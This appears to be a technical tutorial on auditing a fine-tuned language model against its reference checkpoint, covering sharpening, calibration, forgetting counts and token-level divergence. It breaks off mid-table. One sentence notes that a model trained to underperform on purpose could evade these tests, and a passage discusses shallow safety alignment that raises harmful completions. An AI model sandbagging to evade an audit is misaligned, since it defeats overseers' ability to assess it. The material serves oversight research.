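Error positions, where the model's first guess is wrong, matter most because training raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.90 for a token with a probability of 0.10. In a GPT-2 model trained on encyclopedia articles, the actual token moved up the model's ranking at 69 per cent of error positions in training passages and 52 per cent in other passages. Where the model's first guess was right, the figures were 32 and 28 per cent.

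The test works very well after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen passages, it identified 66 per cent of GPT-2's training passages in the encyclopedia experiment, compared with 17.5 per cent for the best earlier method. LoRA leaves much weaker traces:

| Model, trained on news articles | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
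| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Familiarity is therefore a much bigger worry for an auditor when the developer updated all the weights. The Error Zone score can also help distinguish familiarity from sharpening, because familiarity raises the probability of tokens that weren't the model's first choice, while sharpening usually lowers it. If a probe passage scores far higher than passages written after the fine-tune, the auditor should suspect that the passage, or something close to it, was in the training data. The auditor should be careful with short passages, because Ilić and colleagues found that false alarms averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for unseen passages in general.

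For question-and-answer probes, a simple control is to score the same answer after an unrelated question. If an answer's log-probability rises by 3.0 after its own question and by 2.5 after a question about gardening, only the 0.5 difference is specific to the question. The other 2.5 is mostly familiarity with the wording, which isn't always harmless. Ren and Sutherland suggest that it explains why some fine-tuned models answer one question with facts from another.

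### Removing the global change

To find changes that sharpening doesn't explain, the auditor can estimate the sharpening and subtract it. Let L_R and L_T be the log-odds that the reference and tuned models give to the same answer. The auditor fits a straight line through all the items in the probe set and takes each item's distance from it:

L_T ≈ a · L_R + b

residual = L_T − (a · L_R + b)

The scale a is above 1 if the fine-tune sharpened the probabilities. The offset b measures a uniform rise or fall. Pure sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 gives a = 2, b = 0 and residuals of zero.

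In the following example, a fine-tune sharpened five two-answer questions by this amount but also changed something about the fifth.

| Item | Reference | Tuned | Shift in log-odds | Expected from sharpening | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.85 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.20 | 0.99 | 0 |
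| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.81 | 0.99 | −3.0 |

Item 5 stands out in the residuals because its log-odds should have doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 but fell to 1.4, a gap of 3 units. In the raw shifts, item 4 looks the most interesting and item 5 looks much like item 2.

The auditor should report a and b along with the residuals, because a and b absorb a change that affects every item. If the scored answer is a refusal and the fine-tune made the model refuse more on every prompt, b will be large and the residuals will not show the change.

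### When the fit fails

In this example, an ordinary least-squares fit gives a scale of 1.46 instead of 2, because item 5 pulls the line towards itself. Item 5's residual shrinks to −1.8, while item 4, which only sharpened, gets a residual of 1.2. A larger probe set reduces the problem, as does a fitting method that gives outliers less weight. The auditor can also fit the line on prompts that the fine-tune is unlikely to have affected, if there are any.

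With three or more answers, the log-odds of one answer against all the rest don't follow a straight line when the temperature changes. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.50. If two other answers have 0.25 each, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.67. If a single other answer has the remaining 0.50, the same temperature leaves it at 0.50. One of these items would then show a false residual, even though both were sharpened equally. Comparing two answers at a time avoids this, because a temperature multiplies the log of their ratio by the same factor on every item.

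Training also doesn't always act like a temperature, which would scale every log-ratio by the same factor. In the squeezing example, the log-ratio between the first and second answers grew by 39 per cent, while the log-ratio between the second and third grew by only 8 per cent.

Sharpening can also vary by topic. The results of Wang and colleagues imply that a fine-tune could sharpen subjects covered in the model's earlier training more than subjects that were new to it. A single line fitted to all topics would then leave residuals on the previously covered subjects that reflect only that earlier training. Fitting a separate line for each topic removes these residuals but can hide real changes. In the earlier refusal example, where the shifts averaged 3.0 for medicines and 0.2 for cooking, each topic's offset would absorb its own average and the audit would report no change. A reasonable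 compromise is to let the scale vary by topic while keeping one offset for the whole probe set.

### Prompts on which the models disagree

Researchers have studied these changes in confidence while trying to repair the calibration of tuned models. The original models are often well calibrated, as Tan, Yang and colleagues also observed in *BaseCal*, so one approach is to soften the tuned model's probabilities until they match the original's. This requires no correct answers, only fitting a temperature τ that divides the tuned model's logits. If fine-tuning divided every logit by 0.5, for example, the right τ is 2. The fit is least reliable when the two models prefer different answers.

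*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how disagreements between the two models distort the estimate of τ. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives it 0.9. Raising τ brings the 0.9 down towards 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match comes when τ is infinite. Enough items like this make the estimated τ far too high. The straight-line fit has the opposite error, because these items flatten the line and make the sharpening look weaker than it was.

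Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment estimates the temperature τ only from questions on which both models choose the same answer. On a test covering 57 subjects, it cut the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent when the temperature was chosen using the correct answers. An auditor can similarly fit the line only to items on which the models agree, then calculate residuals for every item. This filter would keep item 5 in the example, because both models still prefer the same answer, so the fit must still resist outliers.

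Dropping the disagreements can discard a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a median disagreement rate of 29 per cent on medical exam questions and 47 per cent on mathematics problems. Restoring about half of the disagreements improved calibration, but restoring nearly all of them lost much of the benefit. They therefore weighted each disagreement by how close the reference model came to choosing the tuned model's answer. If the reference model gives its own choice a probability of 0.40 and the tuned model's choice 0.36, the ratio is 0.9 and the item counts almost fully, provided that other pretrained models also support the tuned model's answer. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the item hardly counts. The weighting lowered the average calibration error from 6.7 to 5.1 per cent on the medical questions and from 7.8 to 5.7 per cent on the mathematics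 problems.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiCal*, give the disagreements a temperature of their own. They first estimate how likely the tuned model is to be right on each disagreement, in two steps:

1. How likely is it that either model's answer is correct? The estimate comes from the probability that the reference model gives to the two answers together.
2. If one of them is correct, how likely is it to be the tuned model's? Here they compare the support for the two answers in the later layers of the network, after the point where the models' predictions separate.

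If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.7, the target confidence for the tuned model's answer is 0.56. The method then chooses the temperature that brings the model's confidence closest to these targets. On the same 57-subject test, it reduced Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error from 13.8 to 0.7 per cent without changing any answers.

*DiCal* also shows why an auditor should check agreements and disagreements separately. Suppose a tuned model has a confidence of 0.70 on every question, and is right on 85 per cent of the agreements and 55 per cent of an equal number of disagreements. Its overall accuracy is 70 per cent, so its overall calibration error is zero, even though it is underconfident on the agreements and overconfident on the disagreements. A single global fit can hide errors in the same way.

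These methods estimate whether an answer is correct, not whether the fine-tune changed a disposition. A refusal or a flattering reply has no answer key, so the two-step estimate doesn't apply. For dispositions, the auditor can still list the disagreements separately and rank them by the residual for the two competing answers. A prompt where the reference model narrowly preferred to help and the tuned model narrowly prefers to refuse will then rank well below one where a strong preference reversed.

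## Inferring gained or lost capability from confidence

If a tuned model is less confident on chemistry questions even after an auditor corrects for sharpening, that does not by itself show that the model has become worse at chemistry. Researchers have methods for estimating accuracy from confidence without marking any new answers, but they built these methods for a fixed model that receives new data. The methods can fail badly when the model itself changes.

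### Predicting accuracy without an answer key

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Most classifiers are overconfident, so average confidence overestimates their accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed difference of confidences (DoC), which starts from the known accuracy on old, labelled data:

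predicted accuracy on new data = accuracy on old data − (average confidence on old data − average confidence on new data)

Confidence here is the probability of the most likely class. Suppose an image classifier labels 76 per cent of the old images correctly, with an average confidence of 0.82, and its average confidence on new images is 0.62. Average confidence alone would predict an accuracy of 62 per cent on the new images. DoC subtracts the 0.20 drop in confidence from the old accuracy and predicts 56 per cent. This prediction is exact if the classifier is as overconfident on the new images as it was on the old ones.

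Guillory and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 23 points lower on average on new images, which included sketches, artworks and video frames. They fitted a linear regression on artificially corrupted images to predict the drop in accuracy from DoC. On the natural changes, the regression cut the prediction error by 46 per cent. Standard measures of the distance between two sets of images did not predict the drop reliably.

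Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident answers instead of averaging confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Mark the model's answers on the old data to find its error rate.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of old answers with confidence below t equals that error rate.
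3. Predict that the error rate on new data is the share of new answers with confidence below t.

Suppose a classifier is right on 60 per cent of the old data, and 60 per cent of its answers on that data have a confidence of at least 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70. If only 45 per cent of its answers on the new data reach 0.70, the predicted accuracy is 45 per cent. Some wrong answers will be above the threshold and some right ones below it. The prediction is correct if these two groups are the same size, which the choice of threshold guarantees only for the old data.

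The table gives the average error of each method's predictions, in percentage points. All three methods used probabilities calibrated on the old data, and this version of ATC puts the threshold on entropy instead of confidence.

| New data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes to ImageNet | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Types of object missing from training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

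Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) refine these methods in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They adjust the confidence for each class separately, because classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They too keep the model fixed and change the images.

### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can predict accuracy in every case without assumptions about what changed. The method receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data. The proof, for two classes, runs as follows:

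1. Suppose two different accounts of the new labels both fit all of this data. On some inputs, they disagree about the probability of class 1.
2. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first account gives class 1 the higher probability of the two, and 1 wherever it gives class 1 the lower.
3. This classifier makes more errors if the first account is true than if the second is.
4. The method receives the same data in both cases and so makes the same prediction, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

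Predicting the accuracy of any given classifier therefore requires assumptions that leave only one possible account of the new labels. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, but they can lead to different predictions. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an illness, and a test flags 90 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the healthy patients. Overall, then, the test is right for 80 per cent of patients and flags 60 per cent of them. A year later, it flags 78 per cent of patients.

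Under label shift, the test still flags 90 per cent of ill patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, so 80 per cent of patients are now ill and the test is right for 86 per cent of all patients. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient still has a 75 per cent chance of being ill and an unflagged one has a 12.5 per cent chance, so the test is right for only 78 per cent. The test results alone can't show which figure is correct.

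### Applying the methods to two checkpoints

In an audit, the prompts stay the same and the model changes. If the auditor has an answer key, a program can mark the tuned model's answers, so the auditor doesn't need to predict anything. The methods would be most useful for open-ended questions, where a person has to mark each answer. The auditor would mark the reference model's answers once, set the threshold, and count how many of each later checkpoint's answers exceed it.

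Sharpening breaks this procedure. Suppose the reference model answers 60 per cent of a set of two-answer questions correctly, which puts the threshold at 0.70. A fine-tune then sharpens the model's probabilities as a temperature of 0.5 would, without changing any of its answers.

| Share of questions | Reference confidence | Tuned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
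| 20% | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The share of answers above the threshold rises from 60 to 80 per cent, so ATC predicts a gain of 20 points. Average confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.87, so DoC predicts a gain of about 9 points. The true gain is zero. Predictions for real models could even have the wrong sign. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, accuracy fell while highly confident answers became much more common.

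Setting a new threshold for the tuned model would fix the problem, but the auditor would have to mark the tuned model's answers, which would reveal its accuracy directly. The auditor could instead estimate the sharpening and undo it first. In this example that removes the false gain, but it can also remove real gains. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on questions it couldn't previously answer, its confidence and accuracy rose together. A correction that cancelled the rise in confidence would have hidden what the model learned.

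Even with a perfect correction for sharpening, changes in confidence can miss a gain or loss in capability. If a fine-tune swaps the probabilities of the right and wrong answers to a question, the highest probability and the entropy stay the same, so DoC and ATC predict no change in accuracy. Telling whether the model got better or worse requires knowing the right answer.

### Whether confidence still picks out the right answers

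A more modest use of confidence is to rank one model's answers so that a person can check the least confident ones first. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured how well this works by discarding answers from the least confident upwards and tracking the quality of the rest. The result is a ratio that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. After SFT, the ratio fell in 112 cases and rose in 104, and 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant.

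The nearly even split seems to be partly an artefact. Some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, are higher when a model is less certain, and the paper doesn't reverse their sign. In one small model's answers to reading questions, the ratio rose by 0.63 for average token probability and fell by 0.64 for entropy. Both figures reflect the same improvement, but the paper counts the entropy figure as a decline.

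Used alone, average token probability became better at ranking answers in 13 of 18 cases. It improved for all six models on reading questions and for five of the six on translation, but for only two on arithmetic problems. An auditor therefore can't assume that a score that ranked the reference model's answers well will also rank the tuned model's answers well.

The paper also tested whether the scores could identify correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. They became worse at this in 35 of 72 cases, although this count has the same sign problem. With average token probability, the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose in four of the six models. After fine-tuning, it was still only between 0.47 and 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

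A rise in confidence on a particular answer is also weak evidence that the answer improved. From one pass through the training data to the next, 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to reading questions gained confidence without improving, while 8 per cent gained confidence and improved. Some of the answers that didn't improve were probably already right.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) seem to find more stability in *The Magic Correlations*. They pretrained small models on nine data mixtures, fine-tuned them, and compared average confidence with accuracy across 20 tests. On science tests the correlation was about 0.8, so a model usually did better on the tests where it was more confident. The correlation was about −0.1 for common sense and −0.2 for tests of word and sentence meaning. This pattern by subject was largely the same before and after SFT.

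Both findings can be true because Fan and colleagues compared averages for whole tests, while the other study ranked individual answers. Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.85 on an easy test and 0.60 on a hard one. If a fine-tune moved the highest confidences in each test from right answers to wrong ones, both averages could stay the same. Fan and colleagues' correlation wouldn't change, but confidence would no longer help find the errors.

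The stability may not extend to larger models either. Fan and colleagues also measured the correlation, across data mixtures, between confidence on a test before SFT and confidence on it afterwards. It averaged 0.68 for models with 240 million weights and 0.39 for models with a billion. The science result rests on only four tests. For common sense, average confidence was a poor guide to accuracy even before fine-tuning, so an auditor has little reason to read a fall in confidence as a loss of ability.

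### Counting answers lost and gained

To check whether confidence shifts reflect changes in capability, the auditor needs some questions with known answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) marks each question before and after training, then counts the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the model may have lost the right answer to 10 per cent of the questions and gained none, or lost 25 per cent and gained 15. Harmon and colleagues point out that learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

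On multiple-choice tests, guessing also produces such changes. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is then one lucky right guess on average, so if accuracy is a, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the expected number of right-to-wrong changes due to luck:

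chance changes = (1 − a_before) × (1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

The expected number of lucky wrong-to-right changes is the same. In the first case above, with four options, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 per cent. Subtracting it reduces the measured loss from 10 to 8 per cent. (The paper gives about 6 per cent for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The correction is too small when the same questions are hard for both models. Suppose both reliably answer the same 60 per cent of questions correctly and choose at random among four options on the rest, so that each has an accuracy of 70 per cent. Luck alone would turn 0.4 × ¼ × ¾, or 7.5 per cent, of the answers from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 3 per cent, so the fine-tuned model appears to have lost the ability to answer 4.5 per cent of the questions, even though its ability is unchanged. An auditor can measure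 the effect of luck more directly by running the reference model twice, with the options in a different order each time, and counting how many answers change.

A low count can also mean that the model had little capability to lose. Under the same assumptions, a reference model that scores 40 per cent on a four-option test answers only about 20 per cent of the questions correctly without guessing, so it can lose at most that 20 per cent.

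With these counts, the auditor can test whether the confidence shifts are informative, for example by sorting the questions by how much the correct answer's log-odds fell. If 30 per cent of the questions with the largest falls went from right to wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the others, large falls are a useful sign of lost answers on that subject. The size of the fall will never perfectly predict which answers were lost. On a two-answer question, a fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the model's answer right, while a much smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes it wrong.

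### Answers that flip between checkpoints

Even an answer that went from right to wrong may be recoverable. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 13 reasoning models with the models they started from. On average across three tests, the questions that the starting model got right and the reasoning model got wrong made up between 6.1 and 16.0 per cent of all questions, depending on the model. One reasoning model, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, improved from 42.5 to 56.6 per cent on olympiad problems, but 9.2 per cent of all the problems were ones that its starting model had solved and it got wrong.

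They then trained three Qwen2.5 models themselves, with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and tested eight checkpoints from the reinforcement learning runs as well as checkpoints from SFT. Many answers alternated between right and wrong during training. Depending on the model and test, between 6.4 and 56.1 per cent of questions had a right answer at some checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. (The paper's abstract calls this a share of the final errors, but by its definition it is a share of all questions.)

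Lucky guesses could explain much of the upper end of that range. The highest figures come from GPQA, a difficult science test with four options per question. A model that made a new random guess at each of eight checkpoints would answer 65 per cent of questions, or 0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁷), correctly at least once and then incorrectly at the last checkpoint. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the olympiad problems, where the figures were 15 to 19 per cent.

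A comparison of only two checkpoints depends partly on when the developer happened to save them. If the auditor has several checkpoints from late in the fine-tune, a wrong answer in all of them is better evidence of lost capability than a wrong answer in only the last.

### Lost knowledge, a refusal or a new format

A persistent fall in the probability of a correct answer has at least three possible explanations. The model may have lost the knowledge, it may now refuse to give the answer, or it may give it in a form that the auditor didn't score. Harmon and colleagues warn that their counts can't show whether knowledge was lost or the test failed to elicit it. When they read individual answers, they found coding models that placed answers inside Python code, and others that didn't reply with an option's letter when the options were numbers. The amount of forgetting they measured therefore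 depended heavily on how the marking program extracted the answer.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.80 and the tuned model gives it 0.10. Three further measurements on both models can help to explain the fall:

| Measurement | Reference | Tuned: lost knowledge | Tuned: new refusal habit | Tuned: new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the usual format | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
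| Refusal, in any wording | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Correct answer in any format | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correct answer after a supplied opening | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The second and third rows cover many wordings, so the auditor must estimate them by sampling and reading answers. For the last row, the auditor writes the start of the reply, such as "Aspirin inhibits the enzyme" in the earlier example, and scores the next words. The opening must not give away the answer, and both models need the same opening because it could make the question easier.

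Adding a few worked examples to the prompt also tests for a format problem. Harmon and colleagues found that such examples reduced the coding models' trouble with formats. If examples about unrelated subjects restore the correct answer, the fine-tune probably didn't erase the fact. Reasoning models may write hundreds of words before answering, so the auditor should let them finish reasoning and then score the answer. The answer's probability immediately after the question is weak evidence of what they can work out.

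The explanations can also overlap. A fine-tune might make a model refuse most medical questions and also forget some of the answers, in which case supplying the opening of an answer would restore only part of the lost probability. An answer that stays unlikely under every prompt tried is good evidence of lost knowledge but not proof, because another prompt might bring it out. A model trained to underperform on purpose could also fail all these tests.

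Gains in confidence need the same checks. Harmon and colleagues found large improvements in mathematics after instruction tuning, and suggested that much of the improvement came from models making better use of what they already knew. To test for this, the auditor can give the reference model worked examples and a clear answer format. If its accuracy then matches the tuned model's, the fine-tune mainly made an existing capability easier to use.

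## Finding the points in an answer where the two models part

A shift in the score for a whole answer doesn't show which words caused it. To find them, an auditor can compare the two models at every position in the text:

1. Choose a prompt and one answer to it, and give both models the same text.
2. At each position, record each model's probabilities for the next token, given the text so far.
3. Calculate the KL or JS divergence between the two distributions.
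4. Look for positions where the divergence is far above its usual level.

Both models receive the same preceding words, so a peak at the fiftieth token reflects a difference at that token, not an earlier choice that made two answers diverge.

Averaging the JS divergence over an answer would hide peaks at individual tokens. Suppose the divergence is 0.5 at two tokens of a 200-token answer and 0.001 at the other 198. The average is about 0.006, which a fine-tune that shifted every token slightly could also produce.

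If you sum the KL divergences across the positions in each answer, then average over answers the tuned model wrote, you get its KL divergence from the reference model over whole answers. The peaks therefore show which positions contribute most to that total. The equality doesn't hold for text from another source.

### Early findings on chat and safety training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took the Llama 2 chat model's answers to 1,000 questions and checked how the raw Llama 2 model ranked each token. The chat model's token was the raw model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", while factual content usually matched. The differences shrank as the answers went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training mainly teaches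 a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

Ranks can hide changes in probability, since a token that rises from 0.4 to 0.95 may rank first both times. The raw model was also given the chat model's opening words, so it only had to continue an assistant's answer.

To study safety training, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat and raw versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers that another model had written to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1 per cent of its own replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues began the raw Llama 2's replies with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per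 cent, depending on the wording.

They suggest that training rarely affects the later tokens. People don't normally write example answers that start to help and then refuse, and a model that always refuses in its first words gets no feedback on what it would have written otherwise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that training has little effect on tokens that the preceding text already makes nearly certain.

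An auditor who scored only the first few tokens would miss much of what three newer training methods change. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 9.0 with the paper's own method, compared with 3.3 with a baseline. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to help, and the divergence peaks near the decision instead of at the start. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts.

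### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

The most detailed study of this kind, *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions tuned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). One version used SimpleRL. The other used DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the reference model and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The main test was AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and each model wrote 32 answers per problem. Meng and colleagues calculated the JS divergence at each position in the tuned models' answers.

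The divergence was near zero at over 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and over 83 per cent for DAPO. On average it was highest at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the models format the result and stop, but individual answers had peaks throughout. The team found similarly sparse changes in Qwen3-8B, in Mistral-Small-24B and on science questions.

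Positions with little divergence mostly had low entropy. For SimpleRL, divergence peaked mainly where the reference model had high entropy. DAPO also changed some tokens that the reference model had been nearly certain of, so an auditor who checked only high-entropy positions would miss some of its changes.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a much stronger link between a token's entropy and the size of its log-ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on mathematics text written by a reference model. A tenth of the tokens accounted for 70.3 per cent of the total shift. Sharpening alone could produce part of the correlation, because a token's probability can hardly rise if it is already 0.99.

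At the peaks, reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. The tuned model's first choice was in the reference model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. The reference model gave a probability below 0.01 to only about 5 per cent of DAPO's first choices at these positions.

SFT changed far more positions, and the divergence stayed high throughout the answer. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT model was trained on a separate set of 42,000 reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce sparse changes. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a variant that changes many more positions than the standard method and promotes tokens to which the reference model gave low probability.

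These measurements could miss rare behaviours because Meng and colleagues usually kept only each model's most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.7, before calculating the divergence. Suppose the probability of a refusal falls from 0.999 to 0.80 and the probability of an agreement to help rises from 0.001 to 0.20. The cutoff would leave only the refusal in both models' distributions, so the divergence would be zero, compared with 0.07 for the full distributions. The team checked that the changes were still sparse with nearly full distributions, but an auditor looking for rare behaviour should use the full distributions from the start.

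### Swapping tokens between the models

A peak shows only that the models make different choices at that point. Both choices might lead to the same result. Meng and colleagues tested this with an experiment they call cross-sampling:

1. The reference model starts writing an answer, and the program calculates the JS divergence before each token.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold, the program draws the next token from the tuned model instead.
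3. The reference model continues from the new text until the next peak.
4. After a fixed number of swaps, the reference model finishes the answer alone, and the program marks it.

The reverse experiment starts with the tuned model and inserts tokens from the reference model. The table gives the number of swaps per answer that changed the token, and their share of all tokens.

| Test and method | Tokens inserted from | Swaps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
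|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Tuned | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| | Reference | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Tuned | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| | Reference | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Tuned | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| | Reference | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Tuned | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | above 33% |
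| | Reference | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | below 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to create or destroy the whole gain from SimpleRL. This is stronger evidence than divergence alone because it shows how changing the tokens affects the answer. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, so an auditor can't tell which peaks matter just by reading them.

Part of the result follows from the method, however. If the program swaps at every position where the KL divergence exceeds ε, the mixture's KL divergence from the tuned model over whole answers is at most ε times the average number of unswapped positions. With an ε of 0.001 and an average of 1,000 unswapped positions, it is at most 1. The mixture will therefore always reproduce the tuned model if the threshold is low enough. The thresholds in the experiment were too high for this formula to guarantee much, but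 the divergence at most unswapped positions was probably far below them.

Accuracy rose gradually as the program swapped in more of the tuned model's tokens, and much more slowly when it chose the positions at random. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that swapping about 4 per cent of tokens, chosen by disagreement between the models, worked better than swapping 25 per cent at random or the first 25 per cent.

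Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, report that they exactly matched the tuned model's accuracy by inserting its token wherever the two models differed. Both models always chose their most likely token, so this procedure copies the tuned model's answer word for word and the match was guaranteed. In a more useful test, they inserted the tuned model's token wherever the reference model's entropy was high, whether or not the models disagreed. This matched the tuned model's accuracy in one of four pairs, came close in another and recovered part of the gain in the other two.

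The direction of a change can help find the important tokens. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reference model draws a token, and the program replaces it if the tuned model gives it a much lower probability. This took fewer swaps than choosing positions by divergence, which took fewer than choosing them by entropy. Some of the advantage probably comes from the rule itself, because it makes no swap when the reference model happens to draw a token that the tuned model also favours.

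### When an opening word changes the answer

The first few tokens can account for much of a fine-tune's effect, even when they look like a matter of style. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw Olmo-3-7B model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 per cent when it was made to begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the divergence between the models peaked at the first two tokens.

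"Okay" works because of what followed it in the training data. It opened 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave an accuracy of 37.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent without the replacement.

The opening isn't always enough. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems:

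| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 10.0% |
| Reference model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with its own most likely token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Reference model, with the tuned model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Tuned model | 19.3% |

"Alright" alone recovered about a third of the gain. Swapping around 4 per cent of all tokens recovered 90.5 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 109 per cent. The swaps nearly doubled the length of the answers, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, although the reference model still wrote most of the text.

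Zhang and colleagues then sorted 9,099 swaps from successful answers. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and 12 per cent were mathematical formatting. Words that open an answer or signal a pause, such as "Alright" and "Wait", made up about 2 per cent. The tuned model used "Wait" far more often than the reference model, but this alone does not explain the gain, because the word's effect depends on where it appears. When the researchers forced "Wait" into the reference model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent.

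### Choosing the text and ranking the peaks

The pattern of peaks depends on which model's answer the auditor follows. Suppose a fine-tune makes a model refuse a question that it used to answer. The tuned model's refusal may show one peak at the first word, after which both models continue the refusal in much the same way. The reference model's helpful answer shows whether the tuned model would still tend to stop after it had started to help. Qi and colleagues could study this only because they followed harmful answers that the chat models would rarely have written.

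The choice of text also affects the reported percentages. Meng and colleagues used the tuned models' answers, while Akgül and colleagues measured disagreement on the reference models' answers, so their sparsity figures aren't directly comparable. An auditor should use text from both models, as when scoring whole answers.

Ranking positions by divergence alone tends to rank differences in style highest. Kempf and colleagues searched for the tokens with the highest KL divergence between two models and found mainly differences in formatting. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a model in safety training differed most from its teacher. Safety-related tokens made up 29 per cent of them and accounted for 48.3 per cent of the total KL divergence, so more than half of the divergence came from other tokens.

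To rank peaks by their effect on behaviour, the auditor can borrow the idea behind cross-sampling. For each likely token v at a position, the auditor inserts v, lets the reference model finish the answer many times, and records the rate r(v) at which the behaviour appears. If only this one choice followed the tuned model's probabilities, the behaviour's rate would change by

Σᵥ [P_T(v) − P_R(v)] · r(v)

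The following example compares an opening word on a cooking question with a decision to refuse a dangerous request.

| | Opening word | Decision to refuse |
|---|---|---|
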